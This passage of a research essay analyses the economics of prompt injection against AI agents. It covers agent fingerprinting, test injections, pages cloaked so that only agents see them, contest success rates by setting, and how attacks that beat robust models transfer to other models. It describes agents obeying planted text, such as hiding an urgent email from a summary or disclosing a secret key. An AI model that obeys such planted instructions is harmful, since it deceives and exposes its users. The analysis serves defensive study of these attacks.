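Herley's argument depends on individual attention to each victim being expensive. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which could occasionally open a bank account because people use pets' names in passwords. Learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information was worth. An AI system can now search for such details and write a personal message around them for very little money.

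In the invented example, cutting the cost of the email from $2,000 to $200 turns a loss of $1,000 into a gain of $800. Cheaper attacks also make it easier to choose victims. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, the attacker needs one success in 200 instead of one in 20, and can pick targets using a sign that is only 50 times as common among good targets as among other people. Attackers could then target people who weren't worth a week's work, if an attempt takes only a few cents of computing.

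Some evidence suggests that attackers are moving this way. Anthropic rated people who used AI for cyber operations by how much the AI helped them, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. Those figures cover cyberattacks in general, and some of the rise could come from changes in whom Anthropic detects. Google found one elaborate promotional injection on the web that an automated search-optimisation tool seems to have written. Google expects automation to make attacks cheaper and more common. Nobody seems to have measured what share of real injections AI wrote.

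AI may change mass attacks less, since copying a line of text already took almost no effort. It could still help by producing thousands of differently worded versions, which would get around filters that look for a few familiar templates. Attackers would still need a way to turn access into money.

### Finding out what a target runs

An attacker who knows which agent will read a message can tailor the message to that agent's tools and weaknesses. The easiest way to find out is to read what companies publish. Software firms announce which assistants they have added to their products, and some AI companies publish the names and network addresses their bots use.

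The best evidence that attackers use public information comes from GitHub, where 24 of the 43 attacks addressed an agent that the project runs. Web pages provide much less evidence. Of the 7,887 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in HTTP headers, 6,535 were in a header addressed simply to AI. Only 38 were in headers named after ChatGPT or OpenAI, and naming ChatGPT doesn't require any research.

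A website can also track how a visitor behaves. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a test site where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The researchers' software used such habits to distinguish the agents from people and from one another. It detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected one. According to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a site could also use patterns in network traffic.

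Identifying the model inside the agent is harder. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of 14 models as they worked on Wikipedia and Amazon. Their software scored up to 96% at identifying the models, on a measure that penalises both misses and false matches. The lowest score for any model was 45%, and guessing would score about 7%.

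Those results held only when every model used the same software to control its browser. With different control software, accuracy fell almost to chance, though training on examples from both kinds restored most of it. Identification also improved as the agent did more on the site, so an agent that opens one page and leaves is harder to identify. Random delays between actions made the model harder to identify until the researchers retrained the identification software on recordings with delays. An attacker could therefore identify agents by their behaviour, but there seems to be no public report of one doing so.

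### Test injections

An attacker can also plant a harmless instruction and see which agents follow it. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes an 11-day trial in April on a researcher's website. The site contained hidden instructions for AI visitors to request a particular web address, adding their own name and a code identifying the instruction they had read. Of 48 outside requests, 11 included the code, but none included both the code and a real name.

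Most of the 11 requests came from visitors identifying themselves as crawlers from OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu. The write-up treats these requests as partial confirmation that the crawlers executed the instruction, but they may have only extracted the address from the text and fetched it, as crawlers do with any link. Another crawler, Bytespider, apparently did this. OpenAI's crawler left the name blank or copied the placeholder, which link extraction would also produce. One request from Baidu's crawler is harder to explain this way because it gave the name "claude" without the code.

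The trial only recorded visits, but it ended when an unknown person reported its hidden text to the hosting company as a violation of the company's rules.

Site owners already use the same method to expose bots. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 such injections on 41 pages and 18 hosts. The resulting list of agents that obeyed would be just as useful to an attacker.

Some attackers question the agent directly. The security company Lakera studied 30 days of attacks in late 2025 and found that nearly 60% were attempts to extract the system's instructions (*Q4 2025 AI Agent Security Trends*). Those instructions often describe an agent's tools and limits, which would help someone plan a further attack. Lakera also saw people send contradictory or oddly formatted requests, apparently to learn what the system would refuse.

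The 60% is hard to interpret because some of the data came from a game. Lakera's *Q4 2025 Agent Security Trends Report* combines traffic from customers of Guard, the company's protection product, with play in Gandalf: Agent Breaker, an online game where players attack AI agents. The report doesn't give the share from each source. If players supplied most of the attacks, the figure mainly describes what people try in a game.

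Some descriptions of the data leave out the game. Lakera's download page calls the data production traffic, and *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* (Underhill, 2025) describes it as activity across customer environments. *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* (Salivio, 2026) mentions the game. Lakera also reports that indirect attacks needed fewer attempts than direct ones, but gives no numbers in either summary. Most of the examples it prints are requests typed straight to the system, so the data is better evidence about direct injection than about text planted for an agent to find.

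### Pages that only agents see

Once a site can recognise agents, it can show them a different page. Spammers and phishers have long used this technique, called cloaking, to show search engines or security scanners a harmless page and their victims a different one. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025), of the software company JFrog, reversed this with an internal documentation site that looked normal to people but asked coding agents for a secret key. The coding tool Cursor disclosed the key with each of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test was small, used models from 2025, and doesn't show that real attackers are doing this.

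Selective serving would make counts of injections unreliable. Khodayari and colleagues and Google both searched Common Crawl, which holds only what each site served to an ordinary crawler. If sites that now show an injection to everyone began showing it only to browser agents, the counts would fall even though those agents still encountered every injection. A scan could find such pages by visiting each address twice, once as an ordinary browser and once as an agent, but nobody seems to have published a large scan of this kind.

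Not every attacker would benefit from showing the message only to agents the site recognises. A site owner trying to turn away all AI systems has no reason to hide it from some of them. A fraudster has more to gain, because selective serving delays discovery, but misses every agent the site fails to recognise. Agents that run in a user's own browser are the hardest to recognise, since they often have the same browser details and home internet connection as the user. Crawlers that announce themselves are the easiest, but they usually can't pay for anything.

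### Compliance by setting

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* provides the best comparison of how often agents follow planted instructions across different kinds of work. It reports on a public contest that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. The organisers designed 41 scenarios. In one, an assistant checks for urgent email, and the planted text is an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The published success rates exclude a trial round of four scenarios.

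| Setting | Scenarios designed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, such as shopping, health and finance assistants | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use, through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

Coding agents may have done best because the organisers built those scenarios from real coding sessions, which probably resemble the material in models' safety training. The ranking of agent types also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%), and so was Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%). Three of the 13 models couldn't process images and were left out of the computer-use scenarios, so the averages don't all cover the same models.

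The choice of model mattered more than the setting. The most vulnerable model had an attack success rate 17 times that of the most robust, while the highest rate for a setting was about twice the lowest. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Their scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with their vulnerability, and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

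The contest tested models from 2025. The newer figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from different tests, so they can't be added to the table.

### Do robust models deter attackers?

Published rates describe other people's attacks on other set-ups, so attackers can learn more by buying the product their target uses and testing their own text on it in private, as Guardio did with Comet. This works for popular assistants but is much harder for a hiring screener or an ad checker that only its owner can run.

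An attack that works once in private testing may fail the next time. When the contest's organisers reran winning attacks on the same model, many failed, though those that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time.

An attacker who doesn't know which model the target runs has a reason to practise on a robust one. Breaking it takes longer, but the attacks that succeed often work on other models too. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the agent's task as a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

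A robust model should deter an attacker who targets a single victim, but only if the attacker knows which model the victim's assistant uses. If the finance director's assistant followed 0.2% of injections instead of 2%, the attacker's expected takings would fall from $1,000 to $100, and the attacker would have to cut costs twentyfold to break even or find another victim.

A mass attack is different because the attacker benefits from whichever agents are weak. Suppose 90% of the agents visiting a page follow 0.1% of injections and the other 10% follow 8%. The average success rate is 0.89%, and nine in ten successes come from the weak group. If the robust agents stopped following injections entirely, the attacker would lose only a tenth of the successes and would have little reason to take the page down, so the robust agents would be safer but would still read just as many injections.

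There is little sign so far that failure deters attackers. People kept attacking Irarrázaval's email agent without success, and hackerbot-claw tried Datadog's Claude-based agent again after failing. Neither case is a good guide to how professional fraudsters would behave, because the first was an open challenge and the second attack took almost no effort to repeat.

### Popularity, openness, privileges or weakness

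Each term in the attacker's calculation gives a different reason for choosing a target. Targeting a popular agent increases the number reached, and an agent open to strangers is more likely to read the attacker's text. An agent with a weak model is more likely to comply, and a successful attack is worth more when the agent has greater privileges.

Openness has the most evidence. Hidden instructions are far more common in résumés than on web pages, and Gemini CLI's triage agent, which anyone can reach by opening an issue, faces attacks far more often than is typical on GitHub. But openness usually coincides with other factors. For example, job applicants also have a personal stake in the result, which most people who write web pages don't.

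Attackers seem to target agents for their privileges mainly where they can see those privileges. On GitHub, where an attacker can often check what an agent may do, secrets such as access keys were the most common goal. On the open web, where whoever writes a page can't see what a visiting agent can do, requests for money are a small minority. This is what we would expect if Herley's argument is right, though 43 attacks are too few to settle it, and some were probably researchers' tests.

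The effect of popularity is harder to separate from that of other factors. A product with ten times as many users offers up to ten times the return on the same research, which may be why researchers keep choosing Copilot and ChatGPT. However, the developer can end the attack for all those users with one fix. The GitHub projects that attract the most attacks are famous, but several also run public agents and pay for reports of flaws, so their fame may not be the reason people target them.

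The idea that attackers look for weak models has the least evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to follow any of the GitHub attacks in Nakibly and Babo's test, but nothing shows that attackers picked projects for using it. Most injections on the web address any AI. Researchers could test whether weak models attract more attacks by running identical triage agents on similar projects, announcing that half use a strong model and the rest a weak one, and counting the attacks on each group.
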